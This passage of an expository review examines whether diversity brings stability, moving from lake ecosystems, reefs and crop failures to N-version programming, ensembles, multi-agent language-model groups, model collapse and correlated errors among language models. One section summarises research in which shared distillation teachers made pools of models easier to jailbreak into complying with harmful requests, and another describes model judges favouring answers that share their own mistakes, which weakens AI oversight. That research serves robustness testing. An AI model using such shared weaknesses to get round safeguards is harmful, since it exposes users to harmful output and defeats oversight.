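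The positive link among invertebrates could also involve reverse causation, in which stability affects diversity. Suppose a lake normally has ten genera with 10 animals each, for a total of 100 and an inverse Simpson index of 10. In some years one genus multiplies to 110 while the others stay at 10. The total doubles, and the index falls to 3.1 because one genus now dominates. Frequent outbreaks of this kind would lower both the lake's average diversity and its stability, even if diversity had no effect on stability.

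Counting genera would avoid this problem, because the lake has ten genera in every year. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they counted genera without the very rare ones, but the results for algal diversity changed when they included them. The finding that diverse algae go with unstable invertebrates is therefore less secure than the link within invertebrates. Three years is very short for estimating stability, but the relationships between levels persisted when Zhou and colleagues used only records of at least five years.

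### Different measures and different years

Some field studies measure spatial stability, meaning how similar plots are to each other rather than how steady they are over time. In *Global evidence of positive biodiversity effects on spatial ecosystem stability*, Wang, Cadotte and colleagues (2019) analysed 9,640 one-metre-square plots of natural grassland on six continents. They grouped the plots by number of species and found that productivity differed less between plots in the groups with more species.

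A place can be spatially stable in this sense and still have harvests that vary widely from year to year. Suppose three plots with 5 species each produce 50, 400 and 1,300 grams of plants, while three plots with 30 species each produce 350, 400 and 450 grams. The species-rich plots are more alike, but these figures don't show whether any of them is steady over time. The pattern could arise because very barren and very fertile ground both support few species. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the number of species was positively related to productivity in the least productive third of sites and negatively related to it in the most productive third.

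Whether diversity appears to stabilise a community can also depend on which years are studied. *Multiple Stability Mechanisms Act Independently or in Concert* (Duan and Zhu, 2026) describes a 12-year experiment in fertilising and clipping plots of alpine meadow on the Tibetan Plateau. From 2007 to 2009, plots with more species were steadier under most treatments. From 2010 to 2013 they were less steady under every treatment, and from 2016 to 2018 they were again steadier under nearly all of them.

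Fertiliser reduced the number of species in the meadow, while moderate clipping increased it. As in the early Cedar Creek study, these treatments may also have affected stability in other ways. The periods were short, one of them only two years, so some of the reversals may be noise.

### Response diversity outside experiments

Few of these studies measured response diversity directly, although according to the theory it is what should matter. When Elmqvist and colleagues introduced the term in 2003, they supported the idea with examples rather than a systematic survey, so their paper shows how response diversity can protect an ecosystem but not how often it does.

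Jamaica's coral reefs show how a job shared by many species can still go undone when one threat affects nearly all of them. Many species of fish once grazed algae off the reefs, so they seemed able to replace one another. But people fished for nearly all of these species, and by the 1970s had greatly reduced the grazing fish as a group. A sea urchin that nobody fished for kept the algae down. In 1983 and 1984 a disease killed more than nine tenths of these urchins across the Caribbean, and algae spread over the reefs. Hurricanes also damaged the corals, which fell from about half of Jamaica's reef surface in the late 1970s to less than 5% by the early 1990s.

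The grazing fish were redundant, but they all responded to fishing in the same way. The urchin responded differently, so it protected the reef for a while. By then it was the only important grazer left, and a single disease removed it.

The reef also shows why response diversity is hard to measure in advance. Researchers usually estimate how each species' abundance changes with conditions such as temperature or fishing, then compare the species. Records from before 1983 would have shown that the urchin withstood fishing, but not that it was vulnerable to a disease that had not yet appeared. A score based on past disturbances may be a poor predictor of protection against a new one.

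The past is a better guide to disturbances that recur. *The portfolio effect in a small-scale fishery* examines an estuary where salinity largely determines which fish are abundant. The species react differently to changes in salinity, so fishers who catch several species have steadier catches. Their income is steadier still, because the species' prices also tend to move at different times. However, the most important species in the catch tolerates a wide range of salinity, so some of the steadiness probably comes from that one species rather than from variety.

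### The Irish potato famine and the 1970 corn blight

Writers who warn about uniformity often cite two crop failures. The first began in 1845, when late blight, a disease new to Europe, reached Ireland's potato fields. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber, so all plants of one variety are clones. Poor households relied heavily on a single variety, the Lumper, which was highly susceptible. Blight destroyed perhaps a third to a half of the crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846. Over the following years, about a million of Ireland's more than eight million people died and at least another million emigrated.

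Genetic uniformity helps explain the crop failure but not the number of deaths. Blight also ruined potatoes in Belgium and the Netherlands, where far fewer people died. In Ireland, about three million people depended on potatoes for nearly all their food, mainly because they had too little land to feed a family on anything else. Ireland kept exporting food during the famine. The British government first relied on public works that paid very low wages, and in 1847 it closed soup kitchens that had been feeding some three million people a day. Landlords evicted many tenants who could not pay rent.

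More varieties of potato might not have prevented the famine. The other potatoes then common in Europe were also susceptible to blight, though not all equally, so a mixture would have offered limited protection. Access to other foods would have helped much more.

The 1970 epidemic of southern corn leaf blight in the United States is a clearer case of a shared genetic cause. To produce hybrid maize, seed companies must stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves, and for decades they paid workers to remove the male flowers by hand. Maize with Texas cytoplasm made this unnecessary because it produces no working pollen. Cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, carries a few genes that plants inherit from the mother. By 1970 about 85% of American maize had Texas cytoplasm.

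A new strain of the blight fungus produced a toxin that was especially damaging to plants with this cytoplasm. The United States lost about 15% of its maize crop, worth roughly a billion dollars, and some southern farmers lost more than half of theirs. American farmers had been growing many hybrids with different nuclear genes, but most of them shared the vulnerable cytoplasm.

Maize with ordinary cytoplasm suffered much less from the new strain, which is good evidence that the Texas cytoplasm, and not just the weather, was to blame. Seed companies largely returned to ordinary cytoplasm, which was resistant to the toxin, rather than adopting a more diverse set of cytoplasms, and the epidemic subsided.

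We can't estimate how often monocultures fail from these two cases, because people remember them for being disasters, while a uniform crop that yields well for fifty years attracts little attention. Suppose historians can name five collapses of uniform crops. If there have been 50 such crops, each grown for 50 years, the rate is one collapse per 500 years of cultivation. If there have been 1,000, each grown for the same time, it is one per 10,000. To judge whether uniformity raised the risk, historians would also need the rate for mixed crops, including failures that nobody attributed to diversity or the lack of it.

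## Experiments with programs and trained models

Researchers can test computer programs far more thoroughly than crops or lakes. They can run a program on a million inputs, count its successes as well as its failures, and make copies that differ in only one respect. The best-known early test of diversity used programs that people wrote separately, and more recent tests use models trained on data.

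### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a majority vote decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million test inputs.

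If each version failed independently on 100 of the million inputs, any two versions would fail together on an average of 0.01 inputs. Across all 351 pairs, we would expect only three or four inputs to cause more than one version to fail. In the real test, the versions were individually very reliable, but joint failures were substantially more common than they would be if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, in a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this result if some inputs are harder than others.

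Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the one problem their programmers had solved. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Versions with correlated failures can still be more reliable together than one alone, so the experiment does not show that extra versions are useless. But engineers cannot calculate how often versions will fail together by multiplying their separate failure rates.

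Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for very reliable systems, testing cannot establish how often two versions of a program fail together. If two versions never fail together in a million tests, their joint failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a joint failure.

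The method was also expensive, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started experimenting with many versions again. But if one language model writes all the versions, their reliability depends on why that model makes mistakes.

### Failures that rerunning cannot fix

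Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse a similar problem for models that sort cases into two classes. Training usually involves random choices, so training twice on the same data can produce different models. Suppose five banks each train a model on the same loan records, and all five models refuse a good applicant. If the random choices caused the refusals, most training runs would accept the applicant, so five refusals would be unlikely. If the records caused them, nearly every run would refuse the applicant.

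Their example of the second cause is a small group of qualified people who are missing from the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to the group, and data on other people doesn't show that its members repay their loans. If the records cover 1,000 people drawn at random, the chance that they include no one from the group is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. All five banks may then refuse every member.

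| People in the shared records | Chance that the group is missing |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The number of banks has no effect on these figures. Each additional thousand people divides the risk by about 2.7, so the data needed grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the risk is reduced. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learning method that keeps the chance of all the models failing a particular person to at most γ needs at least a constant times log(1/γ) times the data needed for one accurate model.

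Accepting some unfamiliar applicants at random would not solve the banks' problem in the case that Cohen and colleagues construct. There, the right answer is "no" for everyone except one hidden type of person, so an accurate model can say "yes" to only a few unfamiliar types. When the hidden type is absent from the data, even all the models together miss it at least half the time. The proof requires fewer than 1/(2ε) models, where ε is the error rate each may have. With an error rate of 1%, that means fewer than 50 models.

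Separate datasets help with this kind of failure only if they add data. If each of the five banks collected its own 1,000 records, the chance that all five sets lacked the group would be 0.37^5, or 0.7%, the same as for one shared set of 5,000. Splitting a single set of 1,000 into five sets of 200 would leave the chance at 37%. Splitting can help with other failures, such as joint errors averaged over all cases. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that two models trained on separate halves of the data have a better worst-case guarantee on these errors than one model trained on all the data and used twice.

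Rerunning does help when the random choices are to blame. Let q be the chance that one run fails a given person, and assume it is below one half. Suppose also that if the random choices stay fixed and only the dataset changes, two datasets lead to the same decision about that person with probability at least 1 − ρ. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets,

Chance that all k reruns fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

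With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the chance that all five reruns fail is at most 0.24%. But this guarantee excludes up to 10% of datasets, and a bank with one of the excluded datasets might gain nothing from rerunning.

The lower limit on data is a worst case, and real data often contain indirect evidence about a missing group. The theorem also does not cover models that write text or programs. By analogy, though, asking a language model for ten versions of a program may remove its occasional mistakes, but not those caused by gaps in its training data.

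### Varied training data

If missing data cause shared failures, more varied data should help more than additional data of the same kind. Suppose a model has to learn the average colour of a diseased wheat leaf. The colour varies between fields with a variance of 1, and between leaves in the same field with a variance of 4. With m photos from each of F fields,

Variance of the estimate = 1/F + 4/(F·m)

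A thousand photos from one field give an estimate with a variance of 1.004, while a hundred photos, each from a different field, give an estimate with a variance of 0.05. The smaller set is about twenty times as precise because photos from the same field share whatever is unusual about that field.

Varied data can also separate features that would otherwise always occur together. If all the diseased leaves in a training set were photographed under cloud and all the healthy ones in sunshine, a model could classify every photo correctly by the light alone. Adding more photos of the same kind would not correct this, but adding photos of diseased leaves in sunshine might.

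CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet, coped much better than earlier image classifiers with unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons. They concluded that the main one was CLIP's more diverse training data, and that the size of the training set, the use of captions and the training method contributed little or nothing. But internet images differ from a curated collection in many ways, so CLIP's advantage may come partly from training on pictures like those in the tests.

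In *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, Hein and Bongard (2026) began with 100 simulated machines made of springs, each with its own body shape and a small neural network to control it. They trained each machine to move to the right on flat ground, then joined machines in pairs with connectors made of five more springs and trained only the connectors. Some connectors trained on 100 pairs of identical machines and others on 100 pairs of different ones, for the same number of rounds. All the connectors trained on many body shapes, but only the second group had to coordinate two different machines at once.

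Hein and Bongard then tested the pairs in 12 new environments, including slopes, ice, sand and wind, without further training. The single machines had moved almost four body lengths on flat ground but averaged just over two in the new environments. On average, the best results came from pairs of different machines joined loosely by connectors that had been trained on different machines.

Hein and Bongard also swapped the connectors on flat ground to separate the effect of varied training from that of having two different machines. Connectors trained on different machines did almost as well with identical ones, but connectors trained on identical machines could not take advantage of different ones. After varied training, the sensor readings in new environments also overlapped more with those from training. In effect, the varied pairs had already exposed the connectors to many of the disturbances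 that a slope or wind would cause.

This benefit depended on loose coupling, since pairs with tight connectors did poorly in the new environments whatever their training. The advantage of diversity grew in larger groups of 5, 10 and 20 loosely joined machines. The experiment gives clear evidence about cause, but only for simple simulated machines with one task, so it does not show how much variety a language model needs.

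### Ensembles of large networks

For many years, researchers improved ensembles of trained models by making their members disagree more, but this can make ensembles of large neural networks worse. Abe and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers. Encouraging members to disagree during training, even if each became less accurate, could improve ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging disagreement often did not harm the large ones.

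The identity for the error of an average helps explain why. Since the squared error of the average can't be negative, the spread can't exceed the mean individual error. Suppose five networks each give the correct answer a probability of 0.99, so that their squared error is 0.0001. Raising their spread to 0.01 would raise their mean individual error at least a hundredfold. Networks that are already right can disagree only if some become less accurate. Disagreement is more useful on inputs the networks get wrong, but large networks get most inputs right.

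*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe et al., 2022) also questioned whether ensembles have a special advantage on unfamiliar data. It found that a single larger network that matched an ensemble's accuracy on ordinary data could also match its performance on unfamiliar data. The ensembles were useful, but their variety made them no more robust than their accuracy on ordinary data predicted.

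More recent work on language models finds a much larger benefit from using different models. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, built groups of up to 16 agents, each a language model with its own instructions. Agents in a group could run on the same or different small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and have the same or different personas, such as "expert mathematician" and "careful logician". The groups answered seven sets of questions on topics including mathematics, logic and medicine. In some groups the agents answered separately and took a majority vote, while in others they debated for four rounds first.

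| Agents in the group | Best accuracy, vote | Best accuracy, debate | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones (vote / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 65.5% | 65.5% | 16 / 16 |
| Same model, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% | 8 / 12 |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5% | 71.3% | 4 / 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% | 2 / 2 |

Two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7% by vote and 67.9% by debate, compared with 65.3% and 65.5% for 16 identical agents. Giving copies of one model different personas added little, so it was a poor substitute for using different models. Personas added five or six points when the models also differed.

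The comparison may overstate the benefit of variety for someone choosing a system, because the scores for groups that used only one model are averaged over the three models. If three models scored 55%, 65% and 75%, a mixture that scored 68% would beat their average of 65% but do worse than the best model alone. An engineer who can find out which model is best should compare the mixture with that one.

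Variety did not always help. In one set of 70 comparisons, all the groups drew on the same three models and differed only in their personas. Different personas lowered accuracy in only four comparisons and made no difference in one. All five were debates, and three of the four losses were in groups of two. The largest loss was on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, where accuracy fell from 58.7% to 50.0%.

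Yang and colleagues also estimated an effective number of agents from the similarity of their written answers. This number is 1 if the vectors representing the answers' meanings all point in the same direction, and equals the number of agents if the answers are as different as possible. On ARC, a set of science questions, it rose from 1.20 for identical agents that voted to 1.52 for those with different models and personas, while accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. But among agents that debated, different personas alone raised the effective number from 1.20 to 1.35 while accuracy fell slightly. Differences in wording or reasoning do not guarantee that agents will make different mistakes.

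Accuracy also tended to be high where the correct answers were more varied than the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues recommend encouraging different correct lines of reasoning rather than variety in general. However, part of the link between accuracy and varied correct answers may simply reflect the number of answers in each group. If 14 of 16 agents are right, the correct group has 14 answers that can differ and the wrong group has only two, so the correct group can have a much larger effective number.

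### Agents that influence one another

Agents that share their ideas may become more alike, even if they start out different. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in groups of agents that wrote research proposals. For each type of group, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, mostly using the model DeepSeek-V3. They measured the variety of the proposals with a score that estimates the effective number of distinct ideas. When experts judged which of two sets was more diverse, the score agreed with them 87% of the time.

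As groups grew from three agents to seven, this score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by the number of agents gives totals of about 3.1 effective ideas for three agents and 3.3 for seven, so more than doubling the group's size added very little.

How the group worked together mattered more. Groups of junior researchers without a leader scored 8.1 for variety, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.7. When agents discussed as equals, those with senior personas produced more varied ideas than those with junior ones, so seniority alone did not reduce variety. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. Discussions began with more variety when agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, and dividing a group into subgroups helped sustain disagreement.

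The expert groups' proposals were less varied but got the highest overall quality score, 8.5 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for the junior groups, although a language model did the scoring. The study did not test robustness, since nobody disturbed the groups or checked whether their ideas worked. Variety is useful for finding new research topics, but agents lose nothing by agreeing on the right answer to a physics question.

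Interaction does not always cancel out the benefit of variety. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the most varied groups did slightly better when they debated than when they voted without discussion. A persuasive argument about a mathematics problem can lead other agents to the right answer, whereas the proposals had no single correct answer.

### Models retrained on each other's output

Models can also influence one another through their training data. Later models learn from text that earlier models put on the internet, and may gradually lose information, a decline researchers call model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in 1% of the passages a model writes, and its successor trains only on 100 of those passages. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and in that case the successor can't learn it.

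*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether several models resist knowledge collapse better than one. Hodel and West divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model. After training, each model wrote new text, which they pooled, shuffled and divided equally again for the next round of training. They repeated this ten times with two small models, OPT-125M and GPT-2, each with about 125 million parameters.

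The researchers measured how well each model predicted genuine Wikipedia text and averaged the results across models and rounds. Over the first two or three rounds, a single model did best because it had all the data. Over ten rounds, a group of four did best. The group of 16 started badly but improved, while the single model deteriorated quickly.

With a larger version of OPT (350 million parameters), the best number of models over ten rounds rose to 16. This was the largest number tested, so the true optimum could be higher. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round reduced the decline, especially for the single model, but barely changed the best number of models.

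Hodel and West offer two explanations. First, a model learns little from its own output, but it may recover something it has lost by training on the output of a model trained on different text. Second, when the shared text becomes poor enough, training on less of it does less damage. Only the first is a benefit of diversity, since the second comes from giving each model less data. Further tests suggested that neither the amount of data nor the number of models could fully account for the result. Even so, the advantage of four models over one is not a pure measure of the benefit of diversity.

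Hodel and West's measure of diversity has another weakness. Their formula for the effective number of models gives the actual number when all models have equal weight, so sixteen almost identical models would score 16. The experiment shows that dividing the data can slow collapse, but not how different the models must be for this to work.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to commercial models, which are thousands of times larger and learn from a mixture of old and new human writing. In the experiment, generated text replaced most or all of the original text in each round. Developers lose less information if they keep the original text and add to it.

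### Vulnerabilities that models share

All the tests so far concern mistakes or unfamiliar conditions, but a deliberate attacker looks for inputs that make models fail. If one such input works against many models, using several of them gives little protection. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this risk:

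Systemic adversarial robustness = fewest inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the models / number of models

Suppose two pools each contain ten models, and every model has one weakness. In the first pool, the models share the same weakness, so one input defeats all ten and the score is 0.1. In the second, each model has a different weakness, so defeating all ten takes ten inputs and the score is 1. Testing the models one at a time would not distinguish the pools, because an attacker can defeat every model in both.

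Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first compared three pools of models that recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The models in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting values. Those in the second also differed in training data and methods, and those in the third differed in design too. Average accuracy was 98.0%, 98.3% and 99.2% respectively. The third pool was the hardest to defeat with a few inputs, and it kept this advantage when the researchers allowed larger changes to the images.

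The most diverse pool was also the most accurate, so diversity did not reduce accuracy here. But this makes the effect of diversity harder to isolate. The third pool included convolutional networks, which are well suited to images, so some of its advantage may come from having better members. A stricter test would compare pools whose members were equally accurate and equally hard to defeat individually.

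In the second experiment, the researchers took 20 models from the diverse pool and trained them further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. This is distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. The number of inputs needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the models' individual robustness barely changed.

Language models showed a similar pattern. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained ten small models on text from DeepSeek-R1 and tested whether attacks could make them comply with harmful requests. The pool's score, again for defeating 85% of the models, fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. They also tested two pools of larger models, training them first on text from DeepSeek-R1 and then on text from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of inputs needed to defeat every model.

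| Pool | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The first teacher had the greater effect on the larger pool and the second on the smaller one, so neither was consistently worse. Before distillation, the six models already shared enough weaknesses that about three inputs could defeat them all. Using models from several developers gave more protection, but distillation removed part of it.

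These scores are upper estimates of a pool's robustness, because a better search might do the same damage with fewer inputs. Each pool was also scored before and after distillation, so the decline may reflect both the shared teacher and the extra training, which could weaken a model's safeguards whoever the teacher was. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues could separate the two effects by giving each model in a second pool a different teacher and the same amount of extra training. If sharing a teacher causes the decline, the second pool should keep more of its original robustness.

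## Measurements of shared errors among existing language models

A hospital that uses a language model to check prescriptions might add a second model from another company as a backup. The second model protects patients only if it is often right when the first is wrong. Researchers can test for this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. The hospital can't judge it from how the models were trained, because companies keep many of those details secret.

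### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), reports a large comparison of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Most questions on the first had ten options, and those on the second had four. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

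| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if models pick wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Models from the same company agreed more often, but a Google model and one from the company Writer also gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between those two models. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and, where known, shared designs.

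The chance figures are based on the assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose the first 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. If two models err independently, they will pick the same wrong answer in 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the cases where both are wrong. That is more than the HELM average, even though the only connection between the models is that both favor the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

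Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and found the same link with accuracy. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their score counts only agreement beyond that:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of ten-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on about 0.1%, so they would agree on about 81.1% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.811)/(1 − 0.811) = 0.47. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models with close probabilities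 count as similar even when their top answers differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two sets of hard questions, more accurate models had higher similarity scores. The models studied by both Goel and Kim and their colleagues date from early 2025 or before, and newer models have since surpassed them.

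### Open-ended answers

Many requests to language models have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They converted every answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. Two answers with the same meaning score close to 1.

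When different models answered the same prompt, each pair's answers had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family, asked for a motto about success and wealth, wrote the same nine-word motto. Answers to different prompts typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues give that figure only as a guide to the scale, since any two answers about phone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about oxygen.

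For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The answers came from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Models therefore do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

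A river appeared in 90% of the metaphors for time from the 43 models and in 80% of those from 15 newer ones. But people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a reliable set of human answers to the same prompts, so it is unclear whether the models are less varied than people. Two models choosing the same metaphor is also not a failure, so these results are weak evidence about whether one model can back up another.

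### Allowing for difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that separately written programs will fail together if some inputs are harder than others. The same should apply to language models. Suppose half the questions in a test are hard, and two models each get 5% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones wrong. Each model is then wrong on 20% of all questions. If all questions were equally hard and nothing else linked the models, both would be wrong on the same 4%. Because difficulty varies, both are wrong on the same 6.25%, the average of 0.05² and 0.35², even if nothing else links them. On true-or-false questions, the formula used by Goel and colleagues would give these two models a similarity of 0.14, compared with 0 if all questions were equally hard.

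Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty explained little of the link with accuracy. But their check doesn't show how much agreement to expect when questions vary in difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examined this directly in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.

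Their first experiment borrowed a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. It assumes that

Chance that a model gets an item right = Φ(a × ability + d)

where d sets how easy the item is, a sets how sharply it separates able models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing a correct option or rejecting a wrong one. A tempting wrong option is then simply a hard item. They estimated all these quantities from the leaderboard data, subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated between models.

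When they gave every item the same difficulty d, models on both leaderboards appeared strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. Letting d vary shrank the correlations greatly and made some on HELM slightly negative. The rest of the method stayed the same, so allowing for difficulty removed most of the excess agreement.

Their second experiment showed how this method can hide real uniformity. The method has no independent measure of difficulty, so it rates a question as hard when many models get it wrong. Suppose the only models available are ten copies of one model. Each question is then either right for all ten or wrong for all ten, so the method rates some questions as trivial and others as nearly impossible, and it finds no excess agreement even though the models are identical. Now suppose a varied group of other models is added, and half of them answer one of the "impossible" questions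 correctly. If each model independently had an even chance on that question, all ten copies would miss it only once in 1,024 times, so their agreement now looks excessive.

Jo and colleagues tested this by training 57 small models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were of two other types. When they analysed the random forests alone, they found almost no excess correlation between them. When they added the other types, and then 25 artificial models that were equally likely to err on every case, the same random forests appeared increasingly correlated. Similarly, OpenAI's models looked independent on HELM until the researchers added models from other companies.

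No statistical method can completely avoid this problem. Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of joint successes and failures could come from independent models, provided that questions have enough hidden features. An analyst therefore has to decide which features can explain shared errors without counting as monoculture. Most people would accept that models often fail the same question because it requires a long calculation. If they fail it only because every developer trained on the same faulty web page, the shared error looks more like monoculture.

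On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters, which matched their developers better than the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some monoculture. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models are independent once difficulty is accounted for or so similar that the method can't detect the similarity.

### Shared difficulty and backup

How often two models fail together matters more to the hospital than why they do. The table compares three possible pairs, in which each model is wrong on 20% of questions.

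| Pair of models | Both wrong | Second also wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 4% | 20% |
| Independent apart from shared difficulty, as above | 6.25% | 31% |
| Identical | 20% | 100% |

Jo and colleagues' method would find no excess agreement in the first two cases, or in the third if every available model behaved the same way. Yet if someone can tell which answer is right, the second model corrects 80% of the first one's errors in the first case, 69% in the second and none in the third. Shared difficulty reduces the value of a backup, whatever causes the difficulty. The hospital can measure this loss by running both models on old prescriptions for which it knows the right answers, without deciding what counts as an innocent explanation.

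The cause of the shared errors matters when the hospital chooses a remedy. If a prescription is hard to check because the patient's notes are missing, a third model will probably fail on it too. If the prescription is hard only for models trained on similar text, a model trained differently might succeed, much as programs written by different methods can fail on different inputs.

Agreement on the same wrong answer does the most harm when people rely on disagreement as a warning because nobody knows which answer is right, as is often the case. Of 10,000 four-option questions, the middle pair in the table would both be wrong on 625. At the average rate on HELM, they would give the same wrong answer to 375 of these, with no disagreement to warn anyone of the error. If they picked wrong answers at random, they would give the same one to 208.

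Shared errors also cause problems when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen model, for instance, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given too.

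### Predicting which models fail together

Testing every pair of models on every task would take a lot of work, so a way to predict joint failures from ordinary text would help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried this with 38 models (703 pairs), including some released in 2026. They gave each model the 100 prompts that Jiang and colleagues had used and collected 50 answers per prompt.

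They compared the answers by compressing them, as a computer does when it makes a zip file. Compression works by exploiting patterns, so if two texts share patterns, compressing them together saves space. Their starting point was a standard formula:

Distance = (size together − smaller separate size) / larger separate size

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 900 bytes together, they share nothing and their distance is (900 − 400)/500 = 1. If they compress to 600 bytes together, the distance is 0.4.

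The compression distance between two texts can also be small merely because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in each answer, measured the distances again, and subtracted the part of each original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled one. The remainder reflects the order of the text, including its recurring phrases and constructions. They call it inferred generative-process diversity, on the theory that models that produce text in different ways leave different patterns in it.

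They then tested the models on ten sets of questions with definite answers, asking each question five times. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They adjusted this for chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting particular wrong answers were. The adjustment deals with one weakness in the figures from Kim and colleagues, but because it uses each model's overall error rate, it does not fully remove the effect of some questions being harder than others.

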